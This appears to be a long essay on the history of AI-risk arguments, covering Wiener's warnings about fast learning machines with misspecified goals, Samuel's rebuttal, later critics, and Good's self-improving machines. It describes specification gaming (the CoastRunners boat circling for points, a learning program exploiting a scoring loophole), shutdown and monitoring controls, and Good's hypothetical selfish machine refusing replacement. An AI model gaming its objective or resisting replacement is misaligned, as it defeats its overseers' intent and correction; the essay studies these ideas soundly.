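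Wiener wrote that checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, and had therefore escaped from his "completely effective control". The word "control" is too strong here, because although the programmer could not predict the moves, he had fixed the rules and the criterion for winning, and he could switch the computer off. Wiener is more careful in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he admits that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again once he had studied the game a little. He still argues that Samuel would have beaten the program easily if he had foreseen all its habits. That does not quite follow, because a machine can win just by being quicker and more accurate. People lose to pocket calculators at arithmetic although they know every rule the calculator uses.

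Losing at checkers is therefore poor evidence for Wiener's conclusion, but the conclusion does not depend on it. As the machine takes over more of the choice of policy, he says, its designer and operator understand fewer of the stages by which it reaches a result. That is true of the weights in the example above, and more obviously true of a program with thousands of them. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time, though that level might keep rising. His friends expected master-level chess in ten to twenty-five years, and a program reached that standard in 1983, just inside their range.

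Wiener had noted in his earlier book that learning might also change the task itself. He distinguished constraints, which a machine cannot alter, from preferences, which it can. If the designer leaves the rules of chess as preferences, a learning machine may turn "without notice" into one that does something else. Wiener had no example of this happening, because the checkers programs had their rules built in. He did not use the distinction in the Science paper.

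### Too fast to correct

Wiener granted that people might in principle understand any machine they built, but he warned that they might not understand it in time. A machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, and criticism then comes too late to help. Wiener gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before its driver has seen it and reacted. A machine can pose this danger if it is faster than people, even if it is no cleverer.

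Wiener warns that people in charge of a fast machine may have a switch that works, but "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles and still be unable to stand because his body does not tell him what position he is in. He also cites Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water but forgets the spell that stops it. Wiener remarks that if the boy had had to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

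His industrial example is a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gives no figures, but invented ones show how the damage grows. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000, the surplus is 4,000 a day, and after 180 days the owner has 720,000 bottles that nobody has bought. In general,

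unsold bottles = (bottles made per day − bottles sold per day) × days before anyone stops production.

The difference in brackets measures how far the machine's goal departs from the owner's, since he wanted to make money but asked for bottles. The number of days measures how long he takes to find out. If he checked every week, he would have 28,000 surplus bottles, a loss he could absorb. Speed is therefore dangerous only when the machine has the wrong purpose, and the harm is limited if somebody catches the error early.

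The factory story is not very convincing taken literally, because bottles pile up in plain sight and a foreman would complain long before the six months were over. The machine also doesn't need to learn anything. The example works better as a model of harm that builds up where nobody is looking, or that nobody has thought to measure.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has built a much better way to stop its machines than the apprentice had. In November 2026 its *Control Room* described a central system that can halt the output of any AI model running in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if the Control Room itself goes down. This answers the worry that nobody would be able to stop the machine, but Wiener was mostly concerned with the time before anyone decides to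 stop it. A bottle factory that runs day and night makes only about four bottles in 35 seconds, but it made the 720,000 unsold ones over the months when the owner did not know there was a decision to make.

OpenAI uses the system together with monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, adds sandboxes that contain models during research. If Wiener is right, the monitoring matters more than the switch. How much protection it gives depends on how soon it detects trouble and whether it can detect kinds of trouble its designers never imagined. Some actions also happen too quickly for any of this to help, such as a missile launch, which cannot be undone after 35 seconds or even after one.

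### Getting what was asked for

In the best-known sentence of the 1960 paper, Wiener warns that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". The warning depends on that condition. People often give each other badly worded instructions and mostly come to no harm, because they can see what is happening and correct it. *God and Golem, Inc.* makes the same point about wishes in general. People usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. They lose this protection when the machine does all the comparing and nobody can inspect it until the end.

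Wiener took the war game most seriously. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to fire nuclear weapons. A machine could not learn this from experience, because enough nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its designers would have to train it on war games, as armies train officers. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that "would win a nominal victory on points" but sacrifice everything else, including national survival. Wiener later warned that the machine will give no weight to its own side's survival unless the programmers include it in the definition of victory. He knew of no evidence against the assumption that the United States and Russia were already experimenting with such machines.

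Wiener argued that war games have always been out of date, and that nuclear war has no experts to correct them because nobody has fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He also suspected that the people writing the rules would be biased, because estimates that made a nuclear war look survivable sounded patriotic and kept generals and missile companies in business.

This is a better argument than the one from "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener used for fifteen years. He says magic is dangerous because it is literal-minded, so a man who asks for £200 without adding that his son must live may get the money at the cost of his son. But literal-mindedness alone doesn't explain the son's death, since most ways of getting £200 don't kill anyone. In the story, as Wiener himself retells it, a holy man made the paw to teach people the folly of defying fate, so it was meant to grant wishes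 cruelly. The examples of the bottle factory and the war game don't depend on malice. Making as many bottles as possible produces a surplus, and a policy that wins the most points will sacrifice anything that earns none. A misspecified purpose is dangerous when the most effective way to achieve it is harmful, or when success ordinarily causes damage as a side effect.

Wiener was not consistent about which machines are literal-minded. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he describes machines that cannot learn this way and compares them to the monkey's paw. He compares a learning machine to the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as people would have decided. By 1964, he expected automation to be literal-minded "in particular" where the devices learn. His definition of learning shows how both views can be true. A learning machine changes its methods but keeps its criterion,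 so it can find new means while still pursuing the end literally. This makes a mistake in the criterion worse than it would be in a simple machine, because the learning machine will find ways of satisfying it that nobody thought to forbid.

Understanding what people meant would help a more intelligent machine avoid this kind of mistake only if its criterion rewarded acting on what they meant, and somebody would still have to design that criterion. Wiener does not discuss whether greater intelligence would prevent such mistakes, but he does say that a mechanism that seeks goals "will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it for that purpose".

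Wiener wrote that he would very much hate to ride in the first car with automatic steering unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. He accepted the "failsafe" devices then in fashion, which make a machine break down harmlessly, but only for dangers that somebody has already recognised. For work that depends on human judgement, he wanted a person involved throughout. His main example was translation. One could test a machine that translates English into Danish by having a second machine translate the result back, but he doubted that linguists could write formal rules for a good translation. He proposed that an expert teach the machine by correcting it, and that the machine offer several versions of a sentence for the expert to choose from. In time, the machine might need only an occasional refresher course.

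### The clever slave

Wiener also compares machines to slaves, in an argument that does not depend on speed or on badly chosen goals. People want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but Wiener says that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that clever Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome must often have directed masters less intelligent than themselves. As machines become more capable, he says, the dominance Butler foresaw comes nearer.

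If Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to slaves means that such a machine will resent its position, the comparison fails. A slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener had denied in his calmer essay that machines have such wishes. A slave's intelligence threatens the master because the slave would rather be free. Wiener gives no reason why greater ability would make a machine want to be free.

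The comparison with the Greek slave works better as a point about dependence. A master who keeps a philosopher to do his thinking has to rely on what the philosopher tells him, and the less he understands, the less he can check. He may go on giving orders while the slave decides what the choices are. This can happen even if the slave never rebels or wants power. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that the master's control weakens as he stops thinking for himself, which he might prevent by continuing to think. Wiener returns to the Greek slave in 1964 to make this point, mocking people who hope that machines will relieve them of difficult thought.

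### Leaving it to the machine

*God and Golem, Inc.* calls the people Wiener feared most "gadget worshipers". They admire machines for being free of human unreliability, and they like subordinates who never answer back. Wiener thought they also wanted to escape responsibility for terrible decisions by placing it elsewhere, although this motive was harder to prove. Shipwrecked sailors do this when they draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Firing squads do it by using some blank cartridges, so that no soldier knows he fired a fatal shot. A machine that nobody fully understands, and that everybody takes to be objective, would serve the same purpose for an official who has to start a nuclear war. Wiener also warned people not to expect "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance, because they would have to think harder about what they wanted before they started the machine.

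Wiener also argued in the book that machines can reproduce. In his scheme, one machine's responses to random electrical noise contain enough information to set up another machine that behaves the same way. Copying errors would pass to later copies, so natural selection could act on machines, a possibility Butler had only imagined. Wiener found this disturbing to human pride, but he did not list it among the dangers or ask whether machines might improve their successors.

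He was blunter in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. The magazine asked whether talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction. He said it was, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine. He called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said one could call it cowardice. If people turned out to be less clever than their machines, he said, the machines would not have assassinated them: "That will be suicide." He thought people were using computers intelligently in about ten per cent of cases, and that many of the rest were attempts to "buy intelligence that isn't there".

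Wiener had not dropped his earlier arguments. In the same interview he warned that a computer with the wrong criterion might win a war "technically" and destroy everything, and he asked for systems that would tell people when not to push the button. But his emphasis differed from that of the Science paper, though he was giving a short answer to a question about robots for a general magazine. In 1960 he argued that even a careful operator might fail because the machine was too fast for him, whereas in the interview people seem to be safe as long as they stay alert.

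People also hand decisions to machines for reasons other than laziness and cowardice. A general may let a machine choose because the enemy's machine would act before he could decide, and a hospital may do so because the machine makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. Wiener says little about the general's reason, although the arms race was his main example, and almost nothing about the hospital's.

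The second reason was central to a public argument among AI companies in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and thought that in many cases it should. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains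 its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei responded the day the article appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro interprets him as distinguishing whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work without supervision. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

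Wiener blamed laziness or cowardice for what he called leaving it to Tin Mike, but this diagnosis does not fit the dispute over handing decisions to AI well. According to Mills, those who favour handing over some decisions argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to use it becomes irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, which people should prefer once the statistics show that they are safer. Calling this view lazy or cowardly does not rebut it. Nor does Wiener's refusal to ride in an automatic car without a handle, because he was talking about the first trial, before anyone had statistics.

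His argument about criteria is more useful here. A safety record shows how well a machine has done by some measure, under the conditions in which people tested it. Such a record is strong evidence for driving, because crashes are easy to count and the same situations come up every day. It is much weaker evidence for government, because people disagree about what counts as success and the conditions keep changing. Wiener divided work in roughly this way. He was glad to give computers bookkeeping and ticket sales, where everyone knows what a correct result is, but he wanted people to keep the decisions in which choosing the criterion is most of the problem. That supports Amodei's distinction between governing people and doing their work, but it doesn't justify giving machines life-critical decisions in general, because only some of them have clear criteria.

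Wiener's argument is hardest to defend in medicine. He wrote that a machine that completed its diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". It probably would, but doctors also cause ill health and deaths, and he did not compare their harm with the machine's.

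## How did computer scientists and the press answer Wiener?

On 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's paper, Science printed a reply by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example, and he thought Wiener had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He was still disputing Wiener's view in 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death.

### How the checkers program learned

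Samuel wanted computers to learn so that people would no longer have to write out every step of a solution. In the IBM Journal for July 1959, he explained that he chose checkers because it has simple rules and a definite goal. A computer cannot play it by examining every possible game, because that would involve what he estimated as about 10^40 choices and take 10^21 centuries even at three per nanosecond.

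The program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a weighted sum of the position's features, as in Wiener's account of such programs. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine, to find the move that guaranteed the best score.

Samuel supplied 38 features, such as how far the men had advanced and how many kings stood in the centre, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. He also "consistently resisted" the temptation to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play. The only term the program could not change was a count of the pieces, which treated having more than the opponent as good.

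A simplified case with two features shows how learning could change the program's choice of move. Suppose the program looks one move ahead and must choose between advancing a man from the fourth row to the fifth and moving a king onto a central square. By Samuel's definitions, the man's move raises the advancement feature by 2, and the king's move raises the central-king feature by 1. If both weights are 1, the moves score 2 and 1, so the program advances the man. After 42 practice games, Samuel's program had learned weights of −256 for advancement and +65,536 for kings in the centre. With those weights, the man's move scores −512 and the king's 65,536, so the program moves the king.

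The program found its weights by checking its own predictions. After each move, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score was 5 and the new one was 9, the earlier score had been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these errors, and used it to set the weights. From time to time, it replaced the least useful feature with one from the reserve list.

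The program practiced by playing against itself, as two players that Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha changed its weights during a game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, because small changes could not fix the problem.

In the first test, Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. Some fairly good amateurs who played it about halfway through called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then made its adjustments less drastic, and in the first 28 games of a new series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. After 13 or 14 of these games, the program detected that many of its features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting good things as bad. After 28 games it still had odd gaps, and had not learned how to win with two kings against one when the lone king was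 in a double corner.

Another version memorised about 53,000 positions. It played good openings and became a "better-than-average novice", but Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game much.

Samuel wrote that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, while Wiener said 10 to 20. Samuel usually allowed about 30 seconds a move, and games in the first test averaged 68 moves, so about 18 games would fit into 10 hours and the whole test would have taken about 16. The two men had no important disagreement here. They agreed that the program had quickly overtaken its author and that it was clumsy in the endgame.

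### Samuel's refutation

Samuel called his reply a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main passages, in which he says that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and does not have a will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes more of his next claim: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel made an exception only for the occasional malfunction.

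He then wrote that if a machine seems to intend something, the intention is either one the programmer specified in advance or a "subsidiary" one derived from it by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener had not said that it did. Wiener told stories about genies and magic paws because they grant wishes literally, and a machine that does exactly what its instructions specify is literal in the same way. Samuel's view of the machine was very close to Wiener's on this point, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that there was nothing to fear, because he was looking for a rebellious machine and found none.

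Wiener and Samuel did disagree about whether a machine could produce anything that nobody had put into it. Wiener rejected this form of the Lovelace objection outright, and Samuel's results support him. Nobody told the program which of its signs were wrong, and Samuel had withheld what experts know about good play. Samuel could truthfully answer that he had put in the rules for learning, and that everything else followed from those rules and the games. But if "put in" covers every consequence of a program, including those nobody foresaw, then a programmer can put in a disaster without knowing it.

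Others had already begun to find the slogan unsatisfactory. Good (1962) recalled a saying once common at computing symposia, that computers never depart from their programs unless they break down. He thought the saying had helped newcomers understand the early machines but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play checkers and prove elementary theorems.

### Give-away checkers

Samuel's account of intentions leaves a gap between what a programmer intends and what he specifies. In his 1959 article, Samuel wrote that if somebody reversed the sign of the term that counts pieces, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and with learning it would get better and better at giving them away. A programmer who reversed the sign by mistake would have a machine that got better at doing the opposite of what he wanted, even though it had no will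 of its own and followed his specification perfectly.

This is an example of the misspecified purpose Wiener warned about, and it comes from Samuel, who was arguing against him. The mistake is harmless here because the programmer would notice it after a game or two. A misspecified purpose is dangerous in Wiener's sense only if people cannot find and correct it in time. Samuel picked a game with known rules and a definite goal, and remarked that many economically important problems lack definite rules. In those problems, it is much easier to specify the wrong thing and much harder to notice the mistake.

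A footnote in the article describes a less obvious fault. The program learned by making its present score agree with the score it got by looking ahead. Samuel noticed that it could do this by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its predictions would then always be right, but it would have learned nothing about checkers. He closed the loophole by forcing the program to include the piece count. Samuel was careful and had a small program to think about. The designer of a larger program may not think of such a loophole before the program starts using it.

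The subsidiary intentions do not help his case either. Later writers call these instrumental goals, and a person who approves of an end may strongly object to the means. The machine in Wiener's war game pursues an end that somebody gave it, and sacrifices the country to achieve it.

Samuel's choice between magic and the illusion of will is a weak dilemma. A person can believe that people have free will and machines have none, and still worry about a machine with the wrong instructions. Some of Samuel's colleagues also accepted the option he thought absurd. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading AI researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune magazine article, reports their view that genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward.

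### Does the maker have to understand the machine?

The most important disagreement was over Wiener's view that designers would understand less and less of what their machines were doing. Samuel thought they would have to understand more. He told Burck that people would one day write programs that modify their own rules, and programs by which one machine designs and builds a more powerful one. But he argued that a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how, which would require a still greater understanding, and that people would therefore necessarily stay in control.

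Samuel's own program is evidence against this. He admitted in 1959 that he had been unable to define some of the concepts checkers experts appear to use, and that he had found some of the program's features more or less by accident. He understood how the program learned, but that was different from knowing what it would learn, and it played checkers better than he did.

Samuel did allow, as an apparent exception, that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain and that it might act independently of them. The likeliest route to such a machine was an artificial neural network, in which training strengthens or weakens the connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built one called the Perceptron that learned to recognise letters. In 1959 Samuel had set this approach aside because the networks people could build were far smaller than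 those of animals. By 1964 he thought that making a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

Burck also cited others' estimate that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. This does not fit his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. At those prices, the cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, less in total than the United States spent on the Apollo programme. The total reaches $1 quintillion only if every cell connects to every other, which makes 10^20 connections. The estimate was therefore about a hundred million times too high, though no engineer in 1964 could have built such a machine at any price.

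Today's leading AI models are large neural networks, the type of machine that Samuel treated as an exception. He expected people to make progress with such machines only as they came to understand thinking, and to gain control over them at the same rate. Instead, developers have made most of the progress by training larger networks on more data, and they only partly understand the results. Samuel's reassurance was reasonable for programs like his own, in which a person chose every feature, but it does not apply to today's models.

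### Armer and Taube

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, took up the wider argument about machine intelligence. He defended the field in "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", a 1960 paper that reached more readers in a 1963 collection, *Computers and Thought*. He wanted people who denied that machines could think to tolerate research on the question, even if they did not change their minds, because he believed that hostile attitudes were holding it back. He proposed thinking of intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, so that one could compare people and machines without dividing them into those that think and those that do not.

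Armer meant this as a defence of AI, but it fits Wiener's warning quite well. If ability has many dimensions, a machine can be much faster than people but have much worse judgement, which is the combination Wiener feared. Armer's plea for tolerance does not answer Wiener, since research can deserve support and still produce something dangerous.

Mortimer Taube, an expert on indexing and information retrieval, attacked AI for the opposite reason: he thought machines could not think. In *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961), he accused researchers of writing about things they hoped to do as if they had done them. He argued that computers only manipulate symbols by formal rules, and that human language and thought do not work that way. He concluded that projects such as fully automatic translation had no scientific basis.

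Taube usefully criticized exaggerated claims, and progress in the 1960s was much slower than the enthusiasts had promised. But his argument for a general limit on machines has failed, because computers now translate very well. Even if he had been right, he would have refuted only part of Wiener's case. A machine that cannot think will never outwit its owner, but an official who believes it can think may still let it make a decision, and he will do more harm the worse the machine is.

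In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". The word "myth" may be a reply to Taube's subtitle. Samuel described AI as a serious attempt to have machines deal with problems that ought "in all justice" to be theirs, and predicted that it would reduce technological unemployment. This contradicted Wiener's earlier warning about jobs, and Samuel's prediction held up better over the next two decades.

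### Headlines and magazines

Newspapers readily publicised Wiener's warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". According to Pessimists Archive, the coverage treated Wiener as a new and better educated Samuel Butler. Wiener had invited the comparison by citing Butler, but it didn't help his argument. "Evil" suggests a machine with bad intentions, an idea Arthur Samuel found easy to dismiss, and a reader who knew only the headline would have thought Samuel's reply decisive.

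In February 1964 U.S. News & World Report printed the views of Robert Fano beside its interview with Wiener. Fano was an MIT professor who directed Project MAC, which was building a large computer system that more than a hundred people could use at once. Asked whether people should halt computer technology before it was too late, he said that trying to stop such things was like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea. People who tried would be "swamped by the water", but they could build dams and waterworks to control the flow. He also compared the computer to a knife. It could be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but nobody would ban knives just because people can kill with them.

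Fano and Wiener had similar views about the river. Wiener told the magazine that the knowledge was irreversible, and compared it to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But he added that people had held back an advance more than once, and that nobody has to use a new weapon immediately just because it exists. Fano's dams would presumably include such restraint.

The knife is a poor comparison because its user controls what it does, so a responsible owner is nearly all the safety one needs. With a learning machine, the owner chooses the goal but the machine determines how to reach it. Wiener's bottle manufacturer was not irresponsible in Fano's sense, since he wanted to make money and harmed nobody on purpose, but he still went bankrupt.

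Burck's long article in Fortune that October was more thorough. He distinguished three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would make people humiliatingly inferior, and that people would abdicate important decisions to them. He had rejected the fear about jobs earlier in the series. He answered the fear of inferiority mostly with Samuel's arguments, and he took the fear of abdication the most seriously.

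For that he turned to an article in Science by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They warned that people tend to treat special problems as routine calculations. For example, a computer might choose a new highway's route from physical measurements alone, and nobody would ask whether the road would make the place ugly. They thought the neatness of a computer's answers helped people escape responsibility. They also feared that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to use their judgment, which was one of Wiener's main points.

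Ulric Neisser, another psychologist whom Burck consulted, explained why this mattered. People pursue many motives at once, even when they think they are concentrating on one, while a computer works only on the problem it is given. Neisser thought this did no harm in technical work, where the criteria of success are simple. But in social, military and moral decisions the criteria are as complicated as human motives, and a machine can deal only with what its programmer anticipated. This argument is more persuasive than anything Wiener took from folklore, because it explains why a machine might leave out something that everyone cares about without supposing that anyone was stupid or that the machine was malicious.

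Burck conceded that "only fools" would ignore such warnings, but he called them one-sided and said they were based on supposition instead of experience. He was confident because he saw the warnings themselves as evidence that people would probably heed them, and because he thought smarter competitors would easily beat a company that let a computer make its decisions.

The first reason is weak because people have ignored many warnings. The second holds only while the computer's decisions are worse than a manager's. Once they are better, or faster and good enough, a company that keeps its managers is at a disadvantage. The writer in Butler's *Erewhon* had used competition to explain why nobody could stop serving the machines, and Burck did not say why competition would have the opposite effect. His argument also does not apply to nuclear weapons, because a country that loses a nuclear war through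 bad software cannot learn from its competitors afterward.

Burck also thought that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, abdication would be an academic worry, because their judgements would be superior too. That confuses ability with purpose, since a player can have superior judgement about how to lose, as an excellent player of give-away checkers does.

### Samuel in 1981

In 1981 Samuel, by then at Stanford, wrote comments on an early paper of Wiener's for P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. In the version he filed on 3 March, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he praised the paper as level-headed but said that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed a great deal to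 human progress.

Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s partly because he believed that computers would always be much cruder than the brain. In the same comments, Samuel conceded that chips with a million circuit elements had since greatly narrowed the gap, and that people could "confidently expect" computers to invade many of the fields Wiener had thought closed to them. Samuel feared that Wiener's obsession would have been even greater if Wiener had foreseen this.

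Samuel treated that as a remark about Wiener's state of mind, but it is also a fair inference from Wiener's argument. If machines are dangerous when they are fast and people leave important work to them, faster machines with more work are a reason for more concern. Samuel countered that twenty years had passed without a catastrophe. This is some evidence against Wiener, but it is weak evidence about learning machines in charge of wars or governments, because by Samuel's own account people were using computers mainly to store and process information.

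The revised version of 4 March is slightly more cautious than the first. Samuel dropped a sentence that said Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible, and added that many of the difficulties were "still with us". He also added that, although computers had changed, Wiener's earlier conclusion that their dangers came from human stupidity and not from a will of their own was still valid. In the covering letter he told Masani how hard it had been to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much.

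According to another passage in the same file, people who follow Wiener do science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Wiener himself, in his last interview, had blamed the whole danger on human laziness and cowardice.

### The boat that never finished

In 1960 neither man could point to a machine that had done real harm by following its instructions too literally. Researchers have since built machines that follow their instructions literally without doing what was intended. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it, and the researchers had made those points the program's goal. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire,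 crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average the program scored more than human players.

The boat does not show that machines have a will, so Samuel could keep that part of his reply. His account of where a machine's intentions come from is much harder to defend, because nobody at OpenAI had told the program to go round in circles. He could call that a subsidiary intention that followed from the points, but he would then be conceding Wiener's argument that a machine can derive aims from its makers' instructions that its makers do not want.

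The boat case does not fully support Wiener either. The boat did no harm outside the game, and anyone watching the screen could see that something was wrong, whereas the disasters Wiener warned about happen when nobody notices the problem in time.

How much that protects people depends on how much of the work they check. Suppose a machine cheated in this way on one task in a hundred. A person who gave it a hundred tasks and checked every result would expect to find about one case and could correct it. A company that ran a million tasks without checking would have about 10,000 cases and would not know which they were.

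## What did Good argue about machines that design better machines?

Good thought people might make a machine design a more powerful one without first understanding how. Arthur Samuel believed this was impossible, and that the necessary understanding would keep people in control. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) suggested that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without knowing how it works. The paper is the text of a lecture he gave at an IBM research laboratory on 17 December 1958, and it ends with machines that design their own successors. Good was still writing about such machines in 1982. The core of his argument hardly changed, but his ideas about what would keep people safe did.

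### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann had come close to the idea ten years earlier. He began by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, whereas a cat has kittens as complicated as itself, and evolution has produced animals more complicated than their ancestors. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could reproduce and perhaps become more complex in the process.

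In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann outlined a machine that could reproduce. One part builds whatever a coded description specifies, a second part copies descriptions, and a third makes the other two work in the right order. If the machine receives a description of itself, it builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the description. The description does not need to contain a description of itself, because the second part copies it without interpreting it. A copying error can change the offspring, which then passes the change on.

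Von Neumann went further in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In a passage that lukeprog quotes, von Neumann says that automata below a "critical size" can build only simpler automata. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "of higher potentialities" than itself.

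Von Neumann's argument falls short of Good's because a more complex machine is not necessarily better at designing machines. A jet engine is more complex than a bicycle, for example, but neither can design an engine. Von Neumann gave no reason why later automata should improve faster than earlier ones, and in these passages he did not discuss who would control them.

Good's 1959 text also uses the terms "critical size" and "explosion". He may have heard them from someone who knew von Neumann's work, but the only von Neumann paper in his reference list is a different one, and the Illinois lectures were not printed until 1966. Both terms were familiar from the atomic bomb, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. Good later cited an earlier source of his own, his 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, the physicist who had objected to the phrase "electronic brains".

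### Utopia or extermination

About a third of Good's lecture deals with the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's neural network, and most of the rest with the brain and learning. Good was not very impressed by the Perceptron. He listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions, and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. But Good liked the general approach, and expected that efficient thinking machines would eventually combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks like those in the brain.

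Good also defined learning, and his definition went a step beyond Wiener's later one. An organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. Experience might also improve the procedure it uses to make those improvements, and so on. Samuel's checkers program learned in the first sense by adjusting its weights, but it did not discover better ways of adjusting them. Good did not return to this definition when he discussed machines that design machines, though it applies much the same idea within a single machine.

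On the last page, Good supposes that somebody has built, perhaps for $100 million, a machine that can design a better one. He says that an explosion "will clearly occur" at this point, and that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology and people will no longer need to work. He thinks the result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on what the machines do, so the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

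Good doesn't say how to give machines this aim, which is harder than it sounds. The robots in Jack Williamson's 1947 story had nearly the same aim, and they made life unbearable by pursuing it. Good, who spoke a year before Wiener's Chicago lecture on machines with the wrong purpose, seems to have assumed that choosing the right words would be enough.

Good doubted that any mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many, and people would have little chance to adapt. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would produce useful results sooner and lengthen the transition. His premise was wrong, since machines with far less than human ability have been useful for decades. The transition has been much longer than he feared,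 which by his reasoning gives people a better chance to adapt.

Good thought a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not be built within a hundred years. If it was, he guessed it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

### One machine for the world

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described the route in stages. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one to match a human baby for many times the cost, and one to match a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "far faster than has ever occurred before", and medicine would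 make giant strides every month.

Good saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design a much better one to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The machine would then have no reason to refuse, since it would not be replaced. But this would also give a selfish machine more power, a drawback Good does not mention. The example also shows that he was already thinking of machines with an interest in their own survival.

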